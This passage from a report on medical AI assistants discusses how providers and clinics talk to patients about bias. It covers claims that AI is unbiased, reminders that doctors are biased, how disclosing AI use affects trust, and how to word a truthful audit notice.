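Detecting a 10-point difference between groups in how well they tell right advice from wrong takes about 780 independent decisions in each of the four cells, according to the formula for a usability test. Each participant can judge several cases, but one person's decisions will resemble one another, so the total number of decisions has to be larger. If the assistant made too many mistakes in the test, participants would learn to distrust it more than they would at home.

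### Whether to tell patients that AI is unbiased

The statement in Robertson and colleagues' experiment was fictional, and no provider could honestly make it about a current general assistant. Some audits have found little sign that recent models rate Black and White patients' pain differently, but others have found that models' outputs vary with patients' housing, insurance or income. A provider that quoted only the favourable audits would mislead patients even if every figure were correct.

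People can also mean different things by "unbiased". *Laypeople’s Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) found that people of all political leanings approved of algorithms that treated groups fairly and condemned those that favoured historically privileged groups. They disagreed about algorithms that favoured disadvantaged groups. For hiring, liberals rated these as positively as fair algorithms, while conservatives thought them as unfair as algorithms that favoured privileged groups. Some patients might therefore approve of a model that sends people from poor areas to hospital more readily, while others might consider it biased.

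Reminding patients that doctors are biased raises a different problem, because the reminder is true. Wang told Lehigh Business that policymakers could run educational campaigns about human bias, carefully and with a balanced narrative. Supporters can argue that patients deserve to know about unequal treatment and that many have already experienced it. But a clinic that mentions only doctors' bias invites patients to assume that the software has none. Wang said that an AI system would probably share a doctor's tendency to think of diabetes first when a patient is obese. The reminder could also make a patient lose confidence in a good doctor she needs. A clinic that raises the subject should describe the evidence about bias in both its staff and its software.

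Such reminders may also stop working. Seattle University's *SU Professor's Research Shows Bias Salience Makes Patients More Accepting of AI* (2024) notes that people may come to associate bias with machines as they learn how developers train AI. A patient who had accepted an assistant because "robots don't judge" would then lose her reason to use it.

It is less clear how people react when an assistant they expected to be fair turns out not to be, but they may be forgiving. *For Me or Against Me?* reports four studies in which people thought an unfavourable decision was fairer when it came from AI than when it came from a human. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found that people were less outraged by gender discrimination in hiring when it came from an algorithm. If patients react the same way, they could keep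 trusting an assistant long after that trust has stopped being warranted, and clinics would receive few complaints alerting them to the problem.

Most patients would never discover bias from their own conversations, because they can't compare their answers with those other patients get. They would more likely learn of it from the news, and a patient whose clinic had promised fairness might then blame the clinic as well as the software. An experiment could test this by giving some people a promise of fairness, others a frank audit summary and the rest nothing. Everyone would later read the same report of a failed audit and rate their trust in the assistant and the clinic.

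Disclosing that a physician uses AI can reduce trust. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 1,276 adults, people rated a physician's trustworthiness at 3.88 points when AI wasn't mentioned, and at 3.61 to 3.66 when the physician was said to use it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. They were also less willing to make an appointment with a physician who used AI. Clinics therefore have a reason not to disclose AI use, but patients who don't know about it cannot object or check the AI's advice.

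In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warning them about the risk of error reduced how much of its bias they adopted. An evaluator should check that a warning does not also make people reject good advice, especially in a group that already relies on the assistant too little.

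A provider can truthfully describe what it has tested. A notice might read: "In November 2026, we tested this version on invented cases. Its advice on urgency for Black and White patients differed by less than 3 percentage points. It missed 1 in 20 emergencies in both groups. We have not tested it in Spanish." The provider would have to update the notice whenever the model changed. If the test found a gap, the notice should give the likely cause, because Tong and colleagues' participants judged the fairness of unequal accuracy partly by its cause.

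The notice should also tell patients how to reach a person who can review the advice, and that free advice may lead to care they have to pay for. Small print about percentages will not help everyone, so the provider should test the notice the same way as the assistant, by checking whether people in each group get better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice.
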